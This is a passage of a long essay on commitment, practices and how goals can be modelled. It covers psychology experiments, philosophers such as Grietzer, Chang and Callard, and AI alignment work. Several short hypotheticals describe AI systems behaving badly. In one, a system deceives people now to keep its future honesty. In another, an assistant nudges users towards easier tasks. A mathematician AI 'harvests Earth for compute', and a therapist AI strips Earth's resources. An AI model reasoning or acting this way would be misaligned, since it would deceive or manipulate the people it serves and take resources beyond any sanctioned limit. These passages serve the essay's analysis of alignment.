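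In the first experiment, 50 students knew that random drift might push the figure off course. On the tenth and last map, the program instead waited until a student's step revealed which restaurant they were heading for, then pushed the figure one square the other way. This left the other restaurant two steps nearer, but 35 of the 50 students still went on to their original one. The planner never did so in 50 runs. Over all ten maps, students who had taken longer to reveal a destination were more likely to stay with it.

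The second experiment tested for something like the woman's forfeit. Twenty students came to crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and another path, at least as short, kept both within reach. They took the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time when the crossroad was four steps from the start, 65% when it was two steps away, and 43% when it was at the start. The last figure was not clearly different from chance. The planner favored neither path at any distance.

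A preregistered online replication found the same pattern with a smaller effect. Of 61 participants, 31 saw crossroads like the earlier ones. They took the path to a single restaurant 64% of the time after four steps, but only 34% of the time at the start. The other 30 saw the same barriers, but with the restaurants moved by a square each way so that either path kept both restaurants within reach. They showed no preference, so the layout of the barriers does not explain the result. People seem to keep both options open until they choose one, and then to prefer a path that rules out the other.

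In the third experiment, 20 students collected dots on a screen that always showed two. Whenever they reached one, a new one replaced it. They chose the old dot 17% of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was five steps farther away. Cheng and colleagues infer that the students had already committed to the old dot while heading for another. However, the students had also had longer to look at the old dot, and noticing the new one takes a moment. When the two dots were equally far away, the students set off about 50 milliseconds sooner towards the old one.

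Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, report three further experiments in which people committed more strongly in front of others, even though each participant still had an individual task. Participants committed sooner when someone watched and later when someone played alongside them. They also chose goals that kept them out of the other player's way, although nothing required it. These results support the idea that commitment helps with coordination, and suggest that people carry the habit into tasks they do alone.

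### Half-full nets

The restaurant games last seconds and offer no partial progress. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which people accumulate progress and can lose it. Thirty participants filled fishing nets with crab, fish or octopus, and earned a reward only for a full net. On each turn they saw how much of each kind they could add. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched had to empty it first.

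Progress is a good reason to carry on, but a better alternative can outweigh it. Suppose the goal is to fill a net that holds 100 with one kind of catch, and it already contains 60 crab. If the offers are 10 crab or 20 octopus a turn, staying with crab takes four more turns, while emptying the net and switching to octopus takes five. If the crab offer falls to 5, staying takes eight turns and switching is better. Holton and colleagues compared people with a model that sampled possible future offers and chose the option expected to fill the net soonest. The model described people's choices better than simpler rules did, but people held on to their current catch for longer than the model did, especially when the net was fuller.

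Holton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pressure to switch: frustration, when the current catch becomes scarce, and temptation, when another becomes plentiful. As a net filled up, both had less influence on people's choices, but temptation's influence fell more.

Attention may explain why. In a second session, participants had to remember where pictures of the three catches had flashed on a screen, knowing that this would not affect their offers. They were faster and more accurate at placing the catch they were currently collecting than the other two, and the larger this advantage, the more they tended to persist too long (a correlation of 0.50). The philosophy blog post *the will* points out that attention suppresses competitors as well as boosting its target, so an active intention tends to sustain itself. The longer people pursued a catch, the better they remembered its position,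 but their memory for the other two did not get worse, so the memory results show only the boost.

Scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked progress even between decisions. Holton and colleagues then gave the task to 23 patients with damage to different brain areas. The five with damage in that area over-persisted less than the other patients and filled a net in about 0.8 fewer turns. They did no worse than healthy people of the same age, and their choices were no more random. Five patients is a small group, but their results suggest that this area helps cause over-persistence as well as tracking progress.

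### What a cost of thinking can explain

Some researchers doubt that intention is a separate stage. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* draws on reinforcement learning to argue that an agent plans by simulating the outcomes of future decisions, and so selects means and ends together. It cites evidence that people's first choices in two-stage tasks reflect what is likely to be available at the second stage. This is good evidence that people simulate, but Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred one of two equally short paths, and simulation alone gives no reason for that preference.

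A reward model can do better if it also penalises the agent for thinking. In the first restaurant experiment, switching would have saved two steps, so an agent stays on course if the penalty for making a new plan is greater than the value of saving two steps. The same penalty favours the old dot, because the agent may already have a route to it. It can also favour the path to a single restaurant, because an agent on that path no longer has to compare two destinations.

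Other results fit less well. The first experiment's map had no barriers, so planning a new route would have taken almost no thought. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which people saw cartoons and chose, for example, whether to help a hungry kitten or a lost one. There was hardly anything to work out here too, yet adults and children aged four to six tended to stay with their choice even after learning that it would cost more than the alternative.

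The preference for open paths at the start is even harder to explain. If taking the path to a single restaurant saves thinking, it should save the most at the start, when the whole journey lies ahead, yet people avoided it then. A modeller could assume that the disadvantage of settling on a restaurant shrinks as the person walks, but would need independent evidence for this. Preferring either path also takes thought, because people must first work out where each one leads.

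Cheng and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which people act as if an imagined observer were trying to infer their goals. In their model, a person begins to move without a clear intention, infers one from her own first steps, and then acts on it, which strengthens the inference. They report that a version of this model reproduces the preference for the path to a single restaurant. Their explanation is compatible with reward, since a modeller could reward an agent for making its goals easy to infer, but this reward would be different from one for reaching restaurants and saving thought.

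The fishing-net experiment raises a further difficulty. If over-persistence saved the participants thinking, the patients who over-persisted less should have done worse in some other way, perhaps by making noisier choices, but they did not. Holton and colleagues suggest that a narrow focus helps outside the laboratory, where there are more distractions and switching between tasks takes time and effort, but their experiment did not test this.

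### Giving up without deciding to

In all these experiments the agent faces a choice, but the woman's neighbour never decided to stop playing. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) suggests how this can happen. An intention has to stay in memory until it is time to act, and memories change in the meantime. Replaying past experiences can lower the value a person expects from a plan, and disappointments may become easier to recall than successes. On this view, a person reconsiders the plan only when the change has grown large enough to seem worth the effort.

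Memories also lose detail, which can change what an intention rules out. If "learn the cello with this teacher" fades into "do something musical", a choir that meets on Tuesdays no longer conflicts with the plan. *Beyond Deliberation* argues that a filter based only on value could not exclude options in this way, because the person may value an excluded option highly. The neighbour may have liked choirs just as much two years ago, when Tuesdays were reserved for the cello. The argument draws on general findings about memory and does not include an experiment on intentions.

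## Must a rational agent have a final goal?

If someone keeps asking the woman why she sticks with the cello, her answers have to stop somewhere. On a common view, they stop at a final goal, something she wants for its own sake and pursues through everything else she does. Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (2026) argues that rational people have no such goals. The title refers to the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. According to Grietzer, people fit their actions to practices such as mathematics, friendship and art, and an action belongs to a practice roughly as a note belongs to a melody.

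### Practices

Grietzer takes the word "practice" from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). For MacIntyre, a practice is a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People gain goods internal to the activity by trying to meet those standards, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for.

MacIntyre imagines paying a child in candy to play chess, with extra candy for winning. As long as the child wants only the candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. If he comes to value what only chess can give him, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination, he defeats only himself by cheating. Candy is an external good, like money and status, because he could get it in other ways.

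Internal goods include more than the product. In MacIntyre's example of portrait painting, which *Missing the point?* (2026) discusses, they include the life of a painter as well as excellent portraits. The overnight pill could not replace the ten years of playing, though it might supply the product.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Grietzer's formula for acting within a practice is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who does this cares about the future of x and tries to bring it about through acts that are themselves good examples of x. Grietzer contrasts scientists who publish research to spread what they believe to be true with scientists who use fraud, bribery and slander to spread it. If the scientists cared only about how many people ended up believing the truth, the second group might have chosen sensibly.

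The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. His *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists many qualities that good mathematics can have, including insight, rigour, elegance and clear exposition. Work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in others, and Tao thinks the very best work also belongs to a larger story. His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which states that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Mathematicians later found new proofs using different methods, and in 2004 Ben Green and Tao built on this work to prove that the primes contain such sequences too.

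One could read Tao as saying that the larger story is valuable only as a means to more elegant proofs and strong theorems. Grietzer argues instead that if a sense of the larger story reliably leads to many separate kinds of good work, this is evidence that it tracks a real excellence of which those kinds are parts. The evidence is not conclusive, because a mere means can be just as reliable. Sleeping well improves many aspects of the woman's playing, but sleep is not a form of musical excellence. Grietzer can answer that sleeping is not a musical act, but then the argument depends on already knowing which acts belong to the practice.

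### Excellence that leads to more excellence

Grietzer thinks a practice can have a standard of its own only if it meets what the essay calls the material efficacy condition. This condition requires that, among the acts that belong to the practice, the best ones are also roughly the best at bringing about further good acts. The comparison leaves out acts of other kinds, so mathematics doesn't fail the condition just because robbing a bank to fund a mathematics department might lead to more theorems than any proof would.

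Grietzer requires the match to hold only in ordinary circumstances, because it has exceptions. If a billionaire promised to give mathematics 100 billion dollars once Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, did some long division by hand, the money would do more for the field than Lurie's best theorem.

This condition distinguishes playing the cello from doing laundry, which the logics of intention could not do. A woman who plays a scale attentively hears more in it, plays better the next week, and may find better players willing to play with her. Washing clothes well this week does little for next week's washing. But the condition also admits some activities that nobody would want to encourage. A swindler can learn from each swindle and use the proceeds to set up a more ingenious one. Grietzer presents Tao's conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so the example does not refute them, but something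 else must exclude the swindler.

The formula may also look circular, because it explains excellence in terms of bringing about more excellence. Grietzer compares it with health. A healthy tiger or a healthy human tends to be healthy five minutes later, partly because being healthy lets them look after themselves. This is an important fact about health, but it doesn't explain how a healthy tiger differs from a healthy human. Similarly, the formula gives the structure of a practice, but a modeller still has to find a way to score how good each act is.

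### The decision rule

Grietzer offers a first version of a rule for qualities such as kindness and honesty, which can apply to anything a person does. The agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

U(a) = P(a) + F(a)

P depends on how good an example of x the act is, and it has an upper limit. F depends on the total quality the agent can expect from its later acts if it does a, and it is capped at a lower value than P.

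The essay gives no numbers, but suppose that x is good cello playing, that P can be at most 10, and that F can be at most 3. The woman has three options for this evening:

| Act | Present | Future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work slowly through a hard passage | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Play a favourite minuet | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Play badly in an advertisement that pays for ten years of lessons | 2 | 3 | 5 |

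She works on the hard passage, giving up a little quality tonight to play better on later evenings. She refuses the advertisement, and would refuse it even if the company offered fifty years of lessons, because F is already at its limit. She will never give up more than 3 points of present quality for any future. But she would play badly for the advertisement if each of her other options tonight totalled less than 5.

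Many cellists would accept one embarrassing evening in return for ten years of lessons, and that seems reasonable. The rule against such trades is more attractive for honesty and kindness. An AI system that tried to maximise its lifetime honesty might deceive people today to stop them from making it less honest tomorrow. Grietzer argues that we know much better how to act kindly now than what a world with the most kindness would be like, so we should want an agent to work towards future kindness only by kind means. That reason is weaker for the cello, because a cellist can judge quite well what ten years of lessons would do for her.

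The rule also leaves the modeller with choices, including the formula for F. Let N be the total quality the agent expects from its later acts, and suppose F = 3N/(N + 100). If a beginner expects a total of 100, an act that adds another 100 raises F by 0.5. If an accomplished player expects 1,000, the same addition raises F by only about 0.02, so the player who expects the most from her later playing would give up the least to improve it. Other formulas would change these figures, but any function with an upper limit eventually flattens out.

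The modeller must also choose whether to average over chance before or after applying the limit. If an act has a one in a hundred chance of producing a total of 10,000, and otherwise produces nothing, the expected total is 100, which makes F equal to 1.5. If the modeller instead calculates F for each outcome and then averages, the act is worth only 0.03. Grietzer's wording applies the limit to the expected total, which suggests the first method, but only the second gives an expected utility in the usual sense.

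### An unusual utility function?

Grietzer concedes that one could describe these choices as maximising expected utility, with an "unnatural-looking" utility function. This is a small concession, since any behaviour fits some utility function. The difference must lie in what the function depends on.

Grietzer suggests a test that compares two complete histories of the world, which differ only in whether the agent performs a certain act. If the agent's utility function gives both histories nearly the same value, the agent is what Grietzer calls a consequentialist, someone who judges an act mainly by its outcome. The woman fails this test because she would care whether she had played badly in the advertisement tonight, even if both histories contained exactly the same lessons and later concerts.

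A further difference is that the rule can reverse her preferences from one day to the next. Suppose the company wants to film on Tuesday. On Monday, Tuesday's playing is in the future, where one bad evening is a small loss compared with ten years of lessons, so she prefers to accept the next day. On Tuesday the bad playing is in the present, and she refuses. Temptation causes a similar reversal, but here the extra weight on the present protects the quality of her playing instead of her comfort. A single utility function over whole histories can match her actions on both days but not her preferences, because it would have to rank the same two histories in opposite orders.

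Someone could exploit this by selling her a binding contract on Monday and a release from it on Tuesday. Grietzer could reply that arranging to play badly is a poor act for a cellist, so she would give it a low score on Monday as well. That reply works only if signing a contract counts as part of playing the cello.

### Coherence arguments

The main reason for thinking that a rational agent must have a single utility function is the argument that, without one, an agent can lose out through its own preferences. In the simplest version, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she will pay a cent for each swap to something she prefers, three swaps leave her with the option she started with and three cents poorer. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the claim, based on such arguments, that a sufficiently advanced AI system would notice these losses and come to satisfy the axioms of expected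 utility.

Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, needs its own argument. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, credit Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive version. Suppose a woman cannot rank a year of cello lessons against a year of painting lessons, but prefers the cello year to the same year with a €50 fee. She has the cello year. Someone offers her the painting year in exchange, and she accepts because she has no preference between them. The same person then offers her the cello year with the fee in exchange for the painting year, and she accepts for the same reason. She ends up with the cello year she started with, but €50 poorer.

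Elliott Thornley replies that she can avoid the loss if she never accepts an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After she gives up the free cello year, she refuses the cello year with the fee and goes to her painting lessons. Sami Petersen has developed this idea into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such losses.

The reply requires the agent to remember what she has given up. Two people with the same preferences and options might then rationally choose differently because of their pasts. Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle that rules this out, so the dispute is about whether the past can affect what it is rational to do now. A defender of projects has a reason to reject the principle, since a person's two years of learning the cello seem to be part of her reason to practise tonight.

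*Absolutist AI* points out that other arguments of this kind also depend on completeness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends completeness differently, arguing that an agent without it may be unable to choose at all. An agent does need some way of choosing, but if it cannot rank two options, it can still pick one at random or carry on with what it was doing.

Another objection is practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, any agent would take unreasonably long to compute choices that satisfy the axioms. For an agent with such a utility function, avoiding every possible loss might take more effort than it is worth.

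### Options on a par

Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that ignorance does not explain cases like the woman's choice between the cello and painting. The argument challenges a defender of completeness who says that the woman has a preference but doesn't know what it is. Suppose you taste lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the original pie had been equally good, the improved pie would be better than the sorbet, so they were not equal, even though neither was better. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because you are the authority on how things taste to you.

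A modeller can state incomplete preferences like these exactly by giving each dessert two numbers, though no single number could reproduce them. The first number measures comfort and the second freshness, and one dessert counts as better than another only if it is higher on one measure and no lower on the other. If the pie is (3, 1), the pie with cream (4, 1) and the sorbet (1, 5), then the cream improves the pie, but neither version is better or worse than the sorbet.

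Chang separates two ideas that people often confuse. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and options are incomparable if no comparison between them holds at all. For example, a lifetime's achievement clearly does more for someone's well-being than a slice of pie, even if no unit measures both. Chang thinks that hard choices, such as choosing between careers, involve options that are comparable but "on a par", meaning that they differ in value but the difference doesn't favour either.

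Tossing a coin is a reasonable way to choose between two equally good options. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang denies that two options being on a par, rather than equally good, can ever make a coin toss reasonable, and suggests that AI systems should recognise choices between such options and ask for human input. In a February 2026 interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang said people should make these choices through "commitment". In Chang's view, a person who commits to one option gives herself a reason for it that she didn't have before.

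If that is right, a project can begin without a final goal to justify it. The woman had good reasons to learn the cello and good reasons to paint, and by committing herself to the cello she made it the better choice for her. She would then refuse the first swap in Gustafsson's argument.

It is less clear how a commitment can create a reason. Joseph Raz thinks that someone can rationally choose a pear over an incomparable banana because she wants the pear. Chang objects that a relevant want should already have counted in the comparison, and an irrelevant one cannot justify the choice. A critic could raise the same objection to commitments. Chang can answer that the want existed before the choice and the commitment did not. But this explains only why nobody counted the commitment earlier, not why it should count now.

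### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a broader complaint about utility, which would apply even if everyone's preferences were complete. They think that AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, relies too heavily on preferences. A preference is just an ordering of options and doesn't include the reasons for it. Suppose two cellists both prefer to play the minuet at a party, one because the host loves it and the other because it is easy. If someone suggests a third piece, they may disagree about it, and we couldn't predict how from their preference for the minuet.

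In one proposed model of human decisions, a person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as beauty and difficulty. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and chooses from whatever ranking she has. A utility function could describe the ranking if it is complete, but it would leave out the standards. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable in the first place.

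Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. They also think that incomplete preferences could make an assistant safer. An assistant that adds up its reward over all the tasks a user sets has an incentive to talk the user into setting easier ones. That incentive disappears if the assistant has complete preferences about how to do any given series of tasks but none between one series and another. The safeguard is limited, because an assistant with no preference for easier tasks also has no preference against nudging the user towards them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

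### What would someone like me do?

An agent might also decide what to do without starting from preferences. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person as asking what someone like them would do in the present situation. The person answers much as a language model would, by continuing a pattern based on what they have absorbed from their culture. In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, she will likely eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana.

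On this theory, listing one's options and choosing the one with the highest expected value is just another learned pattern. Economists and managers follow it partly because their colleagues would disapprove if they didn't. Leibo and colleagues think that skilled work usually follows the other question. They cite a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who make effective hunting bows without understanding some of the trade-offs in their design. Most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

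Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory is simpler than theories of reward because it needs only one mechanism and no separate utility function. But that mechanism has to contain most of what a person has learned from their culture, so the theory may only have moved the complexity into the mechanism. The theory also risks being able to explain any behavior, since whatever Alice does, a suitable set of memories would have made it the likely continuation.

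Leibo and colleagues explain well why a sour note embarrasses the cellist even when she is alone. She has absorbed a standard and applies it automatically. Their account differs from Grietzer's over what makes a standard good. They take a norm to be whatever a community's habits of approval and disapproval support, and its content may be arbitrary, while Grietzer also requires a standard to lead to further good work. If every cellist in town began to praise a dull way of playing, a player who asked what cellists like her do would adopt it, but Grietzer's player would ask whether it led to further good playing.

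An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), reaches a conclusion about AI similar to that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. It argues that societies work even though their members don't share goals, because societies have ways of preventing and settling conflicts. We should therefore ask whether an AI system behaves appropriately for its setting. What counts as appropriate will differ between a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service agent.

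### Where does a practice end?

Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. The same question applies to an AI mathematician when it opens a programming tool, searches for papers, or "harvests Earth for compute".

The decision rule's result depends on which actions count as playing the cello. Suppose the woman's strings are worn out. If buying strings doesn't count as playing, it scores 0 for the present and at most 3 for the future. Practising on the worn strings might score 7 and 1, so she never goes to the shop. If buying strings does count, then earning the money for them may count too, and it is unclear where to stop. Similarly, an AI mathematician that defined mathematics narrowly would never repair its own computer, but with a broad definition it might count acquiring a million more computers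 as doing mathematics very well.

Grietzer's solution is to recognise support practices, which have their own standards. A good couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without being part of it. This allows for the shop and the repairs, but Grietzer sees that it does not protect outsiders. A therapist AI on Mars might serve one couple well and strip the Earth of resources to serve them better.

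MacIntyre faced a human version of this problem. Angier (2023) explains in a chapter on *After Virtue* that MacIntyre distinguishes practices from institutions, which are formal organisations that pursue external goods. An orchestra needs money, and those who raise it may come to care more about the money than the music. MacIntyre thought practices could resist this corruption only if the people in them had virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness.

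A person can excel at a practice without having those virtues. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns students that what mathematicians consider good and beautiful work can be quite disconnected from ethics, and that pursuing beauty may lead to harmful mathematics. Wolf's condition of worth raises the same problem for whole lives.

Grietzer, like MacIntyre, answers that virtues should stop the therapist from stripping the Earth. Kindness, honesty and respect are practices that govern how an agent carries out all its others. The account's safety therefore depends on these virtues, which must also meet the material efficacy condition, so kind acts must generally be an effective way to bring about more kindness. Grietzer suggests that even if ruthless engineering managers are the most effective, a nice manager can keep becoming more effective without becoming less nice. That would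 allow training to improve a kind agent, but it does not show that the agent would survive competition with ruthless ones. The essay reports no experiment on either point.

### Do machines have practices?

A commenter on the essay's Substack page asks what a machine's own excellence would be. If machines by nature optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If they have some other excellence, Grietzer needs to explain what it is and why it should resemble human virtue.

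Grietzer could say that a machine does not need a practice of its own because it could join a human one, most obviously mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises Tao's 2026 lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, on the field's move from a shortage of proofs to an abundance. AI is already strong at producing proofs and is quickly getting better at checking them. According to Tao, sustained human involvement is still needed to explain results, publish them and put them into a form that later generations can use.

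Tao also warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. When proofs were scarce, a new proof was a fair sign of good mathematics. A system that earns a reward for each proof is like MacIntyre's child playing for candy. It may prove theorems brilliantly, but it has no reason to prefer proofs that lead to further mathematics. On Grietzer's account, it would be taking part in the practice only if it chose its problems partly for what other mathematicians could build on the results.

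## Can a goal be modelled while the agent is still working out what it is?

When a woman took her first cello lesson, she thought that playing well meant playing the right notes. Two years later, she can hear that some note-perfect performances are lifeless, and she would say she had misunderstood her goal. The standards of a practice change over time, and each student also has to discover what they are. A reward function written for her in the first week would have rewarded right notes, which would now be the wrong thing to reward. Nobody could correct it by asking her today, because she still can't say what musicianship is.

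### Aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses "aspiration" to mean the work of coming to care about something whose value one has only begun to grasp. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she contrasts it with ambition. Someone who wants a million dollars and knows exactly what she will get out of it is ambitious, and she will value the money the same way once she is rich. An aspirant is trying to acquire a new desire rather than satisfy one she already has.

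Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. She wants a good grade, and she promises herself chocolate for getting through a symphony, because she doesn't yet enjoy symphonies. A classmate also wants a good grade, but he would accept top marks without any understanding of music, and she would refuse them. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, meaning one that anticipates a value. The reason appeals partly to the person she is now, who likes grades and chocolate, but it also reflects the values of the person she is trying to become, which she can't yet state fully. Callard concludes that decision theory cannot show why the student is rational, because it starts from the preferences a person has at one time.

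Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose the woman comes to value musicianship. If this follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what they implied and has gained no new values. If it doesn't, the change is something that happened to her, not something she did. Callard thinks the dilemma arises from letting the earlier self set the standard for the later one. On her account, the musician the woman is trying to become sets the standard by which her present efforts succeed or fail. This doesn't require backward causation, because her present desires can cause the whole change while her later values determine whether those desires were on the right track.

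Katsafanas (2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*) doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he set out to make himself enjoy it. As running got easier, one reason against it faded, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. He had good enough reason to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. Katsafanas adds that people seldom understand their goals completely. Someone arguing with a friend may not know how much of the argument comes from jealousy, yet she is still arguing intentionally. Anscombe's theory requires only a rough idea of what one is doing and why. The music student has one, since she can say that people she respects value music and that she wants to find out why.

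This seems right about reasons, and it also lets a modeller specify a goal by pointing to a person instead of describing a result. The method has limits. Katsafanas notices that Callard's aspirants all have someone to learn from, whereas a composer may be trying to write a kind of music that nobody values yet. An account of changing reasons, each good enough at the time, also fits the woman's neighbour, whose reasons for playing may have dwindled until she stopped. A modeller needs a standard to call the woman's change progress and her neighbour's decline, and Callard's later self is meant to provide it.

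Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, criticizes Callard's description of the music student, who never seems to want to listen to music. Wolfson argues that the student's partial grasp of music's value is only a placeholder for the full grasp she will have later, which doesn't explain why she started. Wolfson thinks people already have some acquaintance with what they pursue, and that this motivates them to continue. The student presumably took up the cello because she had heard one and loved it, so a model of her should include that response as well as a placeholder for what she will later come to value.

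Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, raises a difficulty about evidence. A person who is trying to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and her friends may not know either. Callard's student would refuse the offer of top marks and her classmate would accept it, but someone who mainly wanted to think of herself as musical might also refuse.

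### What we assume about wanting

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came to similar questions in 2023 through AI alignment, when he asked what people mean when they hope to build a machine that "wants" something. He observes that when we say a person deeply wants something, we assume much more than that she tends to bring it about. We expect her to interpret it sensibly and not to pursue it so far that it loses its point. If she can't achieve it now, we expect her to try to become someone who can. We also expect her to use what she learns to pursue it, without harming other things she cares about, and to keep doing all this as she changes.

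For example, a cellist who wants to play in tune won't restrict herself to open strings, although an open string on a well-tuned cello is always in tune. A reward function that rewarded her for playing notes in tune would encourage her to play only open strings, unless its designer had ruled that out. Benson-Tilsen doubts that all these features go together even in people. So if a machine has one of them, such as persistence, we can't infer that it has the others.

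Benson-Tilsen also lists dozens of ways in which human wants differ. Six of them bear directly on projects:

| Contrast | An example of each |
|---|---|
| Well understood or half understood | Riding a bicycle; liking a subculture one barely knows |
| Specified in advance or open to interpretation | Settling whether P equals NP; expressing oneself through art |
| Final or provisional | Deciding never to be cruel; following a teacher's taste until one has one's own |
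| About results or about ways of thinking | Having beautiful buildings; considering every side of a question |
| Pursued by a few means or by any | Winning at chess by good moves; winning by bribing the opponent |
| Able or unable to survive a new picture of the world | Caring about conscious beings, even digital ones; values that rest on a belief one has lost |

The woman only half understands her project, which is provisional and open to interpretation. It is partly about how she listens, and she wouldn't want a pill to complete it overnight. A reward function is much better suited to a goal like settling whether P equals NP, because a mathematician can say what would count as a proof before anyone has found one.

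### What states a goal and what makes it work

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes three things that people conflate when they talk of "putting a goal into an agent", as if the agent had a slot for one. The *telopheme* states the effects that a mind will ultimately have, as a utility function does for an idealised agent. The *telophore* is the smallest set of parts that puts this statement into effect. The *telotect* is whatever builds both.

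Suppose the woman sticks a note on her fridge that reads "become a musician". The note leads to evenings at the cello only because of her ear, her habit of practising and her idea of what a musician is. Someone with a different idea of a musician would act differently on the same note. The woman's ear, habit and idea came from her teacher, the recordings she has heard and her own decisions. What makes a goal affect action can also lie partly outside the agent. Benson-Tilsen's example is a machine that a human can modify at will, so the human's judgement helps determine what the machine ends up doing. The teacher has a similar role when catching mistakes that the woman can't hear.

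In the standard model, the reward function specifies the goal, while the description of states and the planning method put it into effect. A designer can therefore change the goal by replacing only the reward function. Benson-Tilsen suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore (what puts a goal into effect), but that humans have no telopheme (a separate part that specifies the goal), or at least not yet. If so, replacing a single part of a person could not give her a different goal.

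Benson-Tilsen later doubted the separation. The original essay asks whether inventing democracy helps to make the goal of democracy operative, or whether the goal becomes operative only once democracy exists. When a commenter took up this question, Benson-Tilsen replied that the concepts "don't really work" as first stated, because people also value processes and qualities of mind for their own sake. For instance, careful listening helps to make the woman's goal operative, but it is also part of what she values in playing. Benson-Tilsen adds that even someone who just likes blueberries must have some way of identifying them, and that the abilities involved are part of what makes blueberries the thing she likes.

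### Revising concepts together

If stating a goal and making it operative aren't separate, we have to reconsider any concept that relies on the difference. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is typical. To explain what it means for an AI system to accept correction, we have to explain what an error is, which requires explaining what the system is trying to do. None of these ideas is clear enough to hold fixed while we revise the others.

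Benson-Tilsen therefore proposes a "hermeneutic net", named after the theory of interpretation, in which researchers work on all the related concepts at once. They develop each concept only until it is useful for examining the others. For "trying", say, they would collect clear examples and near misses, existing formal definitions, and claims people want to make using the word. They would ask what each definition fails to do, try out a better concept, and restate the examples and claims using it. This would show which other concepts need work next. Benson-Tilsen presents the method as an untested conjecture, and it has no clear stopping point.

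The proposal comes with a warning about formal definitions that capture only part of an idea. In a hypothetical example, a researcher hopes to make an AI system safe by making it honest, so that people can ask it what its plans will do. The researcher then trains a second system to read facts from the first one's internal workings, such as where the cheese is in a maze. This may work for facts that people can check. But the researcher originally hoped that the same part of the system would both plan and report, so that no plan could stay hidden. The second system doesn't have this property, and the researcher may not notice once the work has moved on to improving how well it reads facts.

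A modeller could make the same mistake with projects. Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal captures how long a project lasts, but it also fits working overtime to buy an espresso machine. This isn't a fault in their theory, because they were defining intention. It would become one if someone called every persistent goal a project, since "project" is meant to have a narrower meaning.

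### An unknown but fixed reward

A modeller can suppose that the woman has a fixed reward function but doesn't know what it is. She gives each candidate function a probability, maximises expected reward, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a version for robots in 2016. Their robot works for a person who knows the reward, and it learns the reward by observing what that person does. The woman's teacher can take that person's place.

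Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that musicianship is accuracy and a 30% chance that it is phrasing. An evening of drills is worth 6 if it is accuracy and 1 if it is phrasing. An evening spent singing the melody, to find its shape, is worth 2 or 7. The expected values are

- drills: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5
- singing: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.5

so she does her drills. The model also shows why she should ask for advice. If she could find out which candidate was right before choosing, her evening would be worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3 on average, a gain of 1.8.

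She then plays the minuet without a wrong note, and her teacher frowns. If the chance of a frown is 10% when musicianship is accuracy and 80% when it is phrasing, the probability that it is phrasing rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. Drills are now worth about 2.1 and singing about 5.9, so she sings.

All this assumes phrasing was on her list from the start. If she had never thought of it, its probability would have been zero, and Bayes' rule would keep it at zero however often her teacher frowned. A designer could list every reward function a program can compute, but each would still have to refer to things she can represent, and she would need to know in advance how likely a frown is under each.

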